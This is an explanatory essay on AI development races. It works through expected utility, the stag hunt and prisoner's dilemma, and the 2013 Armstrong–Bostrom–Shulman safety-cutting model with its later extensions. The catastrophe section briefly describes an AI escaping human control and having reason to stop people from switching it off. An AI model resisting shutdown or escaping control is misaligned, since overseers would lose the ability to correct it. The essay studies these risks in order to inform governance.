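# AI arms races and expected utility: could competition lead developers to threaten humanity?

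## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

An AI race is a contest to build very powerful artificial intelligence first, in which developers can move faster by being less careful. The developers are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and states that run or direct their own AI projects. Many AI researchers think that a system far more capable than people could escape human control, and some think that it could kill everyone. Developers who believe this and build such a system anyway risk other people's lives as well as their own. Whether rational developers would do that is a separate question from whether anyone should.

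Suppose a developer's engineers think their new system has a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe. They would like two more years to work on safety. But a rival is a month behind, and the engineers think its system has a one-in-five chance of causing a catastrophe. If the developer waits, the rival will launch. Should the developer launch first?

People reasoned this way well before such systems were close to being built. The forum post *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* quotes a footnote in which the philosopher David Chalmers recalled a discussion at West Point, the US military academy. Chalmers asked cadets and staff whether the government might prevent the creation of highly intelligent machines because of the dangers. The consensus was that it would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power built them first. The government would see an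 American system as risky but a Chinese one as far riskier.

### Expected utility

The standard way to reason about such a choice is to compare the expected utility of each act. To calculate it, multiply the value (utility) of each possible outcome by its probability given the act, then add up the results. In symbols, EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o), where A is the act and o ranges over its possible outcomes. The best act is the one with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but encumbered is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry and unencumbered is worth 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take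 it.

We can calculate the developer's expected utility in the same way. Suppose catastrophe is worth 0, the developer's own safe success 100 and the rival's safe success 60 (these figures are invented). Launching now has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 = 90, while waiting has 0.8 × 60 = 48, so launching is much the better bet despite a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

The best choice depends on how far apart the values are, as well as on their order. If the walker's three outcomes are worth 4, 2 and 8, their ranking is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella behind now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. For the developer, let catastrophe be worth −1,000 instead of 0. Launching now yields −10 and waiting yields −152, so a worse catastrophe strengthens the case for going first, because the rival's system is more likely to cause one. Now suppose the rival's risk is only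 one in twenty. With catastrophe at 0, the developer should still launch, since launching yields 90 and waiting 57. With catastrophe at −1,000, it should wait, since waiting yields 7 and launching −10. When the stakes are that high, the choice depends almost entirely on whose system is safer, and competitors are poor judges of that.

An expected utility calculation can count anyone's good. A company can use its own profits as the measure of value, a government its citizens' security, and a philosopher the welfare of everyone who will ever live. Someone can therefore maximise expected utility without being selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who would rather die than let a child die. Its entry *Decision Theory* describes the orthodox theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which values are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable.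 *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) likewise separates self-interested from moral reasons for a state to race to AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI at least as able as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work). A state has a self-interested reason to race if racing serves the state, but a moral reason only if its victory would be much better for the world.

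An expected utility calculation does not supply its own probabilities. They can stand for a person's degree of confidence, an objective chance, or the confidence that the evidence warrants. There are no past launches to count for a machine that nobody has built, so a figure such as "one in ten" is a judgement. A fixed probability may also misdescribe the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects the idea that AI is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a set chance of disaster. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology. On that view, the developer has more than two options, and its choice partly determines the chance of catastrophe.

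### When the rival is choosing too

So far the rival launches whatever the developer does. In a race the rival is making the same calculation, and each side's best choice depends on the other's. Suppose that if both hurry, each has an even chance of being first. If both wait, they finish the safety work, share the result and run a risk of two in a hundred, which makes waiting together worth 98 to each. The rival's figures mirror the developer's, so each thinks the other's system is the more dangerous, and they cannot both be right. The developer's expected utilities are then:

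| | Rival hurries | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer hurries** | 69 | 90 |
| **Developer waits** | 48 | 98 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. This game has two. If the rival hurries, the developer gets 69 by hurrying and 48 by waiting. The same holds for the rival, so it is an equilibrium for both to hurry. If the rival waits, the developer gets 98 by waiting and 90 by hurrying, so it is also an equilibrium for both to wait. Both sides prefer the second equilibrium, but neither can reach it alone. On these figures, a developer should wait only if it thinks the chance that the rival will hurry is below about 28 per cent.

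Equilibria can be good or terrible for the players. *Precision game engineering through reshaping strategic payoffs* gives the example of mutually assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear-armed nations has an incentive to attack because the attacker would be completely destroyed in return. Small changes in the payoffs can turn one game into another. The game in the table is a stag hunt, in which restraint is the best reply to restraint. If each side valued its own safe victory at 120 instead of 100, hurrying would be the better choice whatever the other side did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

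### Catastrophe and domination

The worst outcome in these calculations is an AI catastrophe, in which powerful AI escapes human control and kills or permanently disempowers humanity. The AI need not be malicious or conscious. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain that a system could harm people as a by-product of its goals, for instance by consuming resources they need, and that almost any goal would give it a reason to stop people from switching it off. They count loss of control as one of three dangers of a race. The other two, being overtaken by a rival and setting off a war, are familiar from past arms races. Unlike being overtaken, loss of control also harms the winner of the race.

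People disagree about how likely it is. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by the researcher Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The engineers' figure of one in ten is consistent with that finding, as would be figures several times larger or smaller.

The prize in an AI race is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the 2014 definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had in mind "complete world domination". In the usual account of how AI would provide this advantage, machines that can do most human work, copied in large numbers, would speed up economic and technological progress, including progress in AI itself. A large enough economic and technological lead would then become a military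 one.

### Arms race or technology race

In an arms race, each side tries to keep a stronger stock of weapons than the other, and the contest has no natural end. In a technology race, rivals try to reach a goal first, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the race to the Moon. *Technology race*, a reference entry on the effective altruism site EA Forum, notes that people often call any technology race an arms race.

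AI fits the narrower meaning of "arms race" poorly. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, the defence analyst Scharre (2021) wrote that there was no AI arms race. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) sums up the reasons: AI is a general-purpose technology that nobody can count like missiles, and military spending on it falls far short of the abnormal growth that marks real arms races.

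The idea of a technology race fits better, provided there is a goal to reach. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that a race needs a clear goal state (they say there is no GDP race), and that a decisive strategic advantage would be one. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) deny that AI competition has any finish line. They argue that knowledge leaks, so a leader's advances help its competitors advance too. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it kept its methods quiet, but the release proved that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, but those leads depend more on factories and tacit skill than on ideas.

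The best reply to Arbel and Tokson is that an AI able to improve itself would widen its owner's lead faster than others could copy it. They doubt this, because returns usually diminish and because hardware and electricity would become the bottleneck. The reply is somewhat stronger now than when they wrote in May 2026. In September, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. But Amodei also wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry, which speeds up the followers as well as the leader.

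AI competition therefore looks most like a technology race with valuable prizes along the way but possibly no finish line. Believing in a finish line can do harm even if there isn't one. Scharre warned that perceptions of an arms race could lead competitors to cut corners on testing, and Arbel and Tokson add that each side sees the other's investment as aggression and is drawn into the race. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), but think it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted.

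### Three kinds of conduct

"Threatening humanity" covers three kinds of conduct, and a reason that would justify one may not justify another. The mildest is imposing risk on everyone by hurrying. People who do this do not want a catastrophe, but they accept a higher chance of one in exchange for speed. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has openly accepted this trade-off. In remarks quoted by Arbel and Tokson, he said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose goals do not quite match those of its makers.

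Hostile acts or threats against rivals are different because someone intends the harm. A state might sabotage a competitor's project, bomb its data centres or go to war over it. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, but they think an attack would be much more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

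The most extreme position is to knowingly accept humanity's end. Its closest parallel in the strategic literature is the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang fear that similar thinking could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind. Even those officials would be taking that risk in the hope that humanity survives. To accept extinction itself, a person would have to think a rival's rule worse than no human future, or hold some form of successionism, the belief that AI should replace humanity or that it would be acceptable if it did.

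### The argument, premise by premise

The reasoning that leads from competition to these kinds of conduct runs as follows.

1. The first developer to build very powerful AI gains enormously.
2. Caution costs speed.
3. A rival's victory is bad.
4. The future is worth so much that small changes in the probability of a good one outweigh almost everything else.
5. Developers do, or should, maximise expected utility.
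6. So developers will, or should, endanger others when that improves their chances.

Each premise can be false even if the others are true. The gain may be small or brief if knowledge leaks as Arbel and Tokson describe. It may also fall short of domination. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence.

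Most race models assume that caution slows developers down, including the best-known one, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Amodei thinks that competition can also encourage caution, because recruits and customers favour companies with good safety practices and other companies then copy those practices. Modest precautions may therefore set a company back very little, though larger ones seem likely to slow it considerably. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied to Amodei in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

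Whether a rival's victory is bad depends on the rival and on who is judging. Amodei holds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Rendall and colleagues answer that an American monopoly could also empower dictators in the United States. The premise also includes an unstated assumption that the rival will race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list this assumption separately and deny that it is certain, partly because a developer's own conduct affects what its rivals do. In the table above, the developer's choice depended on whether the rival would race.

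The value of the future matters most for the extreme acts. The economist James Miller, in a passage from *Singularity Rising* quoted in the discussion under *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, imagined a US president who orders a nuclear attack on China to stop a rival AI project. The president accepts over a billion deaths because a safe AI, built without haste, would allow "trillions and trillions" of people to live eventually. Without those future people, the president's argument fails. Ordinary hurrying does not depend on valuing them, since a company that cares only about its own profits can still find the gamble worthwhile.

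The premise about maximising expected utility contains two claims, one about how people choose and one about how they should choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory makes faulty predictions about people's choices in many real situations, though those failures don't show that people are right to depart from it. It is the prevailing theory of how people should choose, but the encyclopedia's entry on its rivals, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), sets out four challenges: infinite or unbounded value, goods that nobody can compare, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Unbounded value matters for arguments from a vast future because it can lead to fanaticism, in which a tiny probability of an enormous good outweighs any modest sure one. A developer that rejects the theory for that reason could still race out of fear or habit, and one that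 fully accepts it could conclude, from different values or different probabilities, that it ought to wait.

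## Cutting safety to win: the basic race model

The developer in the earlier table could only hurry or wait. Real developers also decide how careful to be, and testing slightly less may let them move slightly faster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced a model of this choice that much later work extends. In the model, every team would rather have its own safe AI than a catastrophe, but competition can lead them all to cut safety so far that a catastrophe becomes likely.

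### Teams, scores and payoffs

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, meaning its talent, money and other resources, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

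If the winning team chose safety level s, its AI is safe with probability s and causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − s. Suppose one team has capability 0.8 and chooses safety 0.5, while another has capability 0.6 and chooses safety 0.2. Their scores, capability minus safety, are 0.3 and 0.4, so the less capable team wins and the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent.

The maximum µ sets how much ability matters compared with recklessness. When µ is 10, most teams are so far apart in ability that skimping on safety rarely changes the result. When µ is close to 0, the teams are nearly equal in ability, so skimping decides the race and in equilibrium they take no precautions.

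Each team assigns a utility of 1 to its own safe success, 0 to a catastrophe, and 1 − e to a rival's safe success, where e is the team's enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a catastrophe. All teams have the same enmity and maximise expected utility.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) give two reasons why enmity can be high. The competitors may be bitter rivals, or the technology may be so powerful that coming second is dangerous. They presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks in the race for the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. But even bitter rivals would not risk much to be first with a slightly better fighter jet.

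Enmity is the cost of losing divided by the cost of a catastrophe, so it also depends on how bad a catastrophe is. The developer in the earlier example valued its own success at 100, its rival's at 60 and a catastrophe at 0, so its enmity was 0.4. If a catastrophe is worth −1,000 instead, losing still costs the developer 40, but a catastrophe costs it 1,100, and its enmity falls below 0.04. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets a catastrophe cost more than winning gains and presents this as a departure from the 2013 model, but in the older model's units it is just a lower enmity. If winning is worth 1, losing costs W and a catastrophe is worth −C, then enmity is e = W/(1 + C).

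### How careful the teams are

Armstrong and colleagues work out the Nash equilibrium for three states of knowledge. In each, they look for the point where a team would gain nothing by cutting safety a little further.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is ε × se/µ. The cost is that the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI would now be less safe by ε. That costs ε/n. The gain equals the cost when

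s = µ/(en).

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions.

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability, x, but not the others'. A team wins if all n − 1 others are less capable, which has probability (x/µ)^(n − 1). If it cuts its safety slightly, it overtakes teams that are slightly more capable. Those teams also take more precautions, which makes their scores closer together than their capabilities, so a small cut overtakes more of them. The gain and the cost balance when e(n − 1)s/(1 − s′) = x, where s′ is the extra safety that teams choose for each extra unit of capability. The solution is

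s = x/(en − e + 1),

again with a limit of 1. Strong teams are therefore careful, while weak ones gamble.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, what matters is the gap Δ (delta) between the leader and the runner-up. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking pays whenever se is greater than Δ. To remove the temptation, the leader has to lower its own safety to

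s = Δ/e,

or to 1 if the gap is large enough.

With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader's safety is 0.4. The leader wins, with a 60 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the race is worth 0.4 to the leader and 0.2 to the runner-up. If a rule forced both teams to take full precautions, the leader would still win and both would be better off, with the leader getting 1 and the runner-up 0.5. But if they had only promised to take full precautions, the runner-up could cut its safety to just under 0.8, win, and get nearly 0.8 instead of 0.5. The leader knows this and cuts first. Each team acts rationally given what the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had taken full precautions.

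### Why knowledge can raise the risk

With µ = 1, the formulas give these chances of catastrophe:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each ignorant team chooses a safety level of 1/(1 × 2), or 0.5. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability. The strongest possible team then takes only as many precautions as an ignorant one, and every weaker team takes fewer. The winner's capability averages two-thirds, so its safety averages one-third. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's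 safety equals the gap between the two, which also averages one-third and exceeds 0.5 in only a quarter of races.

An ignorant team has to weigh every cut in safety against the chance that it would have won without the cut. An informed team knows when a cut is worth making. A weak team learns that it will probably lose unless it cuts safety, and two close rivals learn that a tiny cut could decide the race. Some teams also learn that they can be careful and still probably win, but their caution doesn't offset the risk added by the others. At enmity 0.5 the two ignorant teams were already taking full precautions, so knowledge could only increase the risk.

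Enmity and µ determine whether the risk is higher when teams know one another's capabilities or only their own. If teams know only their own, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which requires every team to be weak. As µ grows, the chance of this shrinks in proportion to 1/µ^n, where n is the number of teams. If teams know everyone's capabilities, danger requires only a runner-up close behind the leader, and the chance of this shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/µ. With two teams, enmity 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3 per cent when capabilities are private and 10 per cent when they are public.

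Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to total ignorance, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers today can test one another's released models, so they know far more about where they stand, though each can still hide what it has not released.

### Why more teams usually make it worse

In every case in the table, five teams are more dangerous than two. When capabilities are unknown, a team with more competitors is less likely to win, so it is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. When capabilities are public, the runner-up is usually closer behind the leader if there are more teams.

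Adding teams raises the risk except when capabilities are private and µ is high. With enmity 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five then lowers the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 per cent. Only weak teams cut safety in such a race, and the best team is less likely to be weak when there are more of them. If the teams know one another's capabilities, the same increase in teams raises the risk from 10 to 22 per cent.

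More recent models of competing companies also find that more competitors mean more danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, give each firm a budget to divide between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda's explanation, in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

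In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that if every lab's research carries its own risk of catastrophe, each lab may do less of it as the field grows. But the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, because more labs are taking risks at once. These models are built differently enough that the result does not seem to depend on the particular formulas used in 2013.

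### Enmity above 1

Armstrong and colleagues mention enmity above 1 but leave it out of their analysis. It would mean that teams hate each other enough to prefer a catastrophe to a rival's victory. A later section considers why anyone might think a rival's victory worse than extinction. The consequences below are inferred from the model's payoffs and do not appear in the 2013 paper.

If a team's enmity is 1.5, a rival's safe victory is worth −0.5 to it and a catastrophe is worth 0. Suppose its rival is about to win safely, and the team threatens to launch a system with no precautions unless the rival stops. The threat is credible if the team would want to carry it out when ignored. This team would gain 0.5 by doing so, so its threat to cause a catastrophe could be credible, even though the team is rational and would much prefer to win safely. A team with enmity 0.5 would lose 0.5 by carrying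 out the same threat, so its rival can treat it as a bluff.

A credible threat works only if the rival would rather give in than face a catastrophe, which requires the rival's enmity to be below 1. If both teams have enmity above 1, neither will accept the other's victory. They could settle only on something the model leaves out, such as a joint project or an agreement that nobody builds the AI.

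In the 2013 model only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe, so a team that threatens one must win with no precautions to carry out its threat. It can do this if the capability gap, Δ, is smaller than the leader's safety level. The leader can prevent it by cutting its safety to Δ, which it would already do at enmity 1. When capabilities are public, enmity above 1 therefore adds no risk, because the runner-up has no precautions left to give up. With two teams and µ = 1, the chance of catastrophe stays at 67 per cent. Among ignorant teams it keeps rising, from 50 per cent at enmity 1 to 75 per cent at enmity 2.

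At still higher levels of enmity, the teams would prefer that the race not happen. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to a proposal for sharing the winner's profits, gives a formula for a firm's average payoff before anyone knows who is ahead. With two firms, the payoff is the average safety level times 1 − e/2, where e is enmity. This is negative when e is above 2, so both firms would prefer a certain catastrophe to an even race against each other.

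Later modellers have also kept enmity below 1. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe call this an important limit on their analysis. Their model is meant for leaders who would rather see the other country dominate the world than see both annihilated in a nuclear war. That describes most leaders better than enmity of 1.5 does, but one leader with the opposite preference would be enough to make the threat real.

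### Luck, and the loser's mistakes

In the 2013 model the team with the highest score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace this rule with one that leaves room for luck. They study a race between two states, in which a state with a lead of d in score wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−md)).

In this model, m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is 0, luck alone decides the winner. A state with a lead of 0.1 has a 62 per cent chance of winning when m is 5 and 73 per cent when m is 10. In the limit of infinite m, the state with the better score always wins, as in the 2013 model.

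Luck mostly makes a race safer, since there is little point in giving up safety for a lead that may not matter. It also raises the risk by letting careless laggards win more often, but everyone's added caution usually outweighs this. When states do not know anyone's capabilities, or know only their own, the risk always rises with decisiveness, unless the risk is zero. When capabilities are public, the proof shows only that the risk is higher in an extremely decisive race than in one decided by luck alone.

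Some of the older results still hold under the new rule. Higher enmity never makes the states more careful, and total ignorance is at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability. But whether private or public knowledge of capabilities is safer now depends on how much luck affects the outcome. In a simulation with µ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9, public knowledge is riskier only when m is above about 6. At lower values of m, where the race is less decisive, public knowledge is safer because it lets states see when they are far apart and take fewer risks.

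Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's safety matters, since a state that comes second may have run dangerous tests along the way. They let the winner's precautions count for a fraction γ (gamma) of overall safety and the loser's for the rest. When the loser's share grows, both states become less careful. In the 2013 race between two ignorant teams with enmity 1 and µ = 1, the risk was 50 per cent. If both teams' precautions count equally, the formula from Emery-Xu and colleagues gives 75 per cent. A team with enmity 1 gets nothing from a rival's safe victory, so it places no value on precautions that would make that victory safer. Losers also tend to be the weaker teams, which often cut the most corners.

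This also matters when enmity is above 1, because a team whose own experiments can cause a catastrophe can carry out its threat without winning the race. Giving its rival a large lead would no longer be enough to stop it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with past races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, apparently hoping that the United States would give up. But the Soviet Union did not reveal its actual arsenal. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. This fits the prediction that a competitor will gamble if it thinks it is weak and cannot see its rival's true strength.

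The atomic bomb illustrates decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. As the estimates narrowed, work became secret and spending rose sharply. The physicist Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed this was improbable but did not entirely remove the worry, and the project still went ahead with the first test in 1945.

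These cases fit the model but don't test it well. The missile race was mainly a contest to build more missiles, and Emery-Xu and colleagues do not measure how much safety either side gave up. They also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the bomb project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. A model in which only competition makes people careless cannot explain those risks.

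### When rivals hate each other unequally

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but real competitors may differ a great deal. If capabilities are public, the leader lowers its safety to stop the runner-up from overtaking, so the e in the formula Δ/e is the runner-up's enmity. If the gap is 0.2 and the runner-up's enmity is 1, the leader's safety in equilibrium is only 0.2, even if the leader does not care at all who wins. A well-meaning leader is therefore no safer than a hostile one when the runner-up is hostile, which supports the worry that good intentions at one company are not enough.

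Emery-Xu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a model that assumes democracies mind a catastrophe more than autocracies do. In the model, a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because the autocracy cuts corners and the democracy responds by doing the same.

### What safety costs

In the 2013 model, each unit of safety lowers a developer's score by one unit. If some safety work adds at least as much to the score as it takes away, as Amodei's argument implies, a developer would do that work anyway, and the model would apply only to any further safety work.

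The scale is also artificial, because the model assumes that catastrophe is certain with no precautions and impossible with full precautions. Roussel and colleagues instead use surveys of experts to assume a 15 per cent risk from a state that races, and they assume no risk from one that pauses. The percentages in the table above are therefore no guide to the actual chance of catastrophe, but the model can indicate whether each factor raises or lowers the risk.

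Small improvements in safety can increase the overall risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models two states that learn about a technology over time and can deploy a weaker version that they understand better. When the most powerful version becomes a little safer, a state that was holding back may decide to use it. In one simulation with enmity 0.3, a lagging state can hold back in equilibrium if deploying its most powerful version carries a risk of just over 17 per cent. If the risk is just below 17 per cent, both states always deploy, and the overall risk jumps. Large improvements in safety still reduce the overall risk.

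### A race with more than one move

The teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, each cutting safety a little in response to the others' cuts, but they do not model this. A real developer can also slow down when its systems start to look dangerous, and watch whether its rivals do the same.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can permanently stop development at any time, which ends the danger from further development. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a definite threshold of risk, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. If firms learn very slowly that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and a catastrophe is certain. In their *Cooperating against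 Catastrophe* (2026), firms can hide new capabilities for a while. The longer they can do so, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival reacts, and the harder it is to keep both firms to a slower pace.

Learning how strong a rival is can therefore lead a team to gamble, but seeing what the rival does next lets it answer restraint with restraint. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams might keep their knowledge private when capability or enmity is high, though they admitted that secrecy could hinder trust. The later models make secrecy look unwise in any race where competitors can still change course.

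In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Real labs publish late and withhold some findings, so they would slow down less.

Transparency can also backfire when firms only partly trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that suspect their rival may be the kind that never stops racing. If a firm with this suspicion can detect a stop fairly quickly, it may prefer to wait for its rival to stop first, and if both wait, both keep racing. Stopping at once becomes the better choice again only when detection is faster still.

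## Does the fear of a shared catastrophe stop a race?

In the 2013 model, some team always builds the AI, and the teams choose only how careful to be. Real developers could also agree not to build it until they know how to control it. Many people think such an agreement is hopeless because each side would gain by breaking it, whatever the other did. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any government alert enough to fear powerful AI would also see that a delay of months could leave it permanently behind. He thought the temptation to break the agreement and reach superintelligence first would be too great.

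Hunter Ash, a commentator who describes himself as far from the AI safety camp, argued in 2026 that nuclear weapons have gone unused because a country can build them without firing them, and can fire back if attacked. With AI, he wrote, building and firing are the same act, and the loser has nothing to retaliate with. He concluded that fear of a catastrophe could restrain the two sides only if its probability were well above 50 per cent.

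The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026) replies to both. It argues that people who fear a catastrophe enough are playing a different game, in which an agreement could hold.

### The two games

Suppose each of two sides can build the AI or pause. Game theorists name the four possible payoffs. If only one side builds, it gets the temptation payoff, T, and the side that pauses gets the sucker's payoff, S. Each side gets the reward, R, if both pause, and the punishment, P, if both build.

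In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. Each side does better by building, whether its rival pauses (T > R) or builds (P > S). Both therefore build, although both would prefer that neither did (R > P). In the post's example, a nuclear arsenal costs 1, and a country that has one can take 2 from a rival that does not. Building alone yields 1, and being the only one without an arsenal yields −2. If both countries build, each gets −1.

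In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if they cooperate, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each should hunt the stag if the other will, and the rabbit if the other won't, so R > T and P > S. Both sides also prefer R to P. The post treats using nuclear weapons, as opposed to building them, as a stag hunt. Striking a rival that would have held back yields −2, because the rival retaliates, while holding back yields 0. If the rival is about to strike, striking first yields −4 and holding back yields −5.

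An agreement to pause is much easier to keep in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, neither side wants to break the agreement as long as each is confident that the other will comply, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma a side does best by building even if it is sure its rival will pause.

### The danger at which the game changes

The post's model has four quantities. Winning the race safely is worth W, losing it to a rival's safe AI is worth L, and a catastrophe is worth D to both sides. L and D are negative. Whoever builds first causes a catastrophe with probability p. If nobody builds, nothing changes and both sides get 0. If both build, each has an even chance of being first. The payoffs are then:

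T = (1 − p)W + pD

R = 0

P = (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD

S = (1 − p)L + pD

The game changes where T equals R. Setting (1 − p)W + pD to 0 and solving for p gives the crossover:

p* = W/(W + |D|),

where |D| is the size of the catastrophe without its minus sign. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. The table gives the payoffs on either side of it when W = 1, L = −1 and D = −9.

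| | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| **Build while the rival pauses (T)** | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| **Both pause (R)** | 0 | 0 |
| **Both build (P)** | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| **Pause while the rival builds (S)** | −1.40 | −2.60 |

If the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, as Aschenbrenner's argument requires, but at 20 per cent it is a stag hunt, because building alone is worse than a joint pause. Ash's crossover of 50 per cent is correct only for someone who thinks a catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good. For someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad, the crossover is 1 per cent.

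The harm from losing the race, L, does not appear in the formula, so the fear of losing cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But L can matter when the danger is small. If losing does a side no harm (L = 0) and the danger is below about 5 per cent, both sides would rather race than pause together, so neither has any reason to want an agreement.

According to the post, most leaders of Western AI companies take the danger seriously enough that their own beliefs make an agreement possible. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. But which game a person is in also depends on how bad they think a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be. For someone who thinks a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the crossover is exactly 10 per cent. One reader of the post objected that winning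 could mean shaping the whole future according to one's values, which might be as good as a catastrophe would be bad. The crossover would then be 50 per cent again.

The researcher Katja Grace (2022) had made a similar argument earlier in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Grace starts with an ordinary arms race in which weapons cost 1 and the better-armed side takes 10 from the other. Grace then adds a 50 per cent chance that everything is destroyed if either side builds, in which case each side loses 10. Building alone now yields −1 on average, from equal chances of gaining 9 and losing 11. Passing while the rival builds yields −10, and if both build, each gets −6. Each side should therefore do whatever the other does. On these figures the crossover is at 45 per cent, much higher than in the post's example, because Grace made a catastrophe only slightly worse than winning is good. Grace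 stresses that the figures are invented and that the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building AI.

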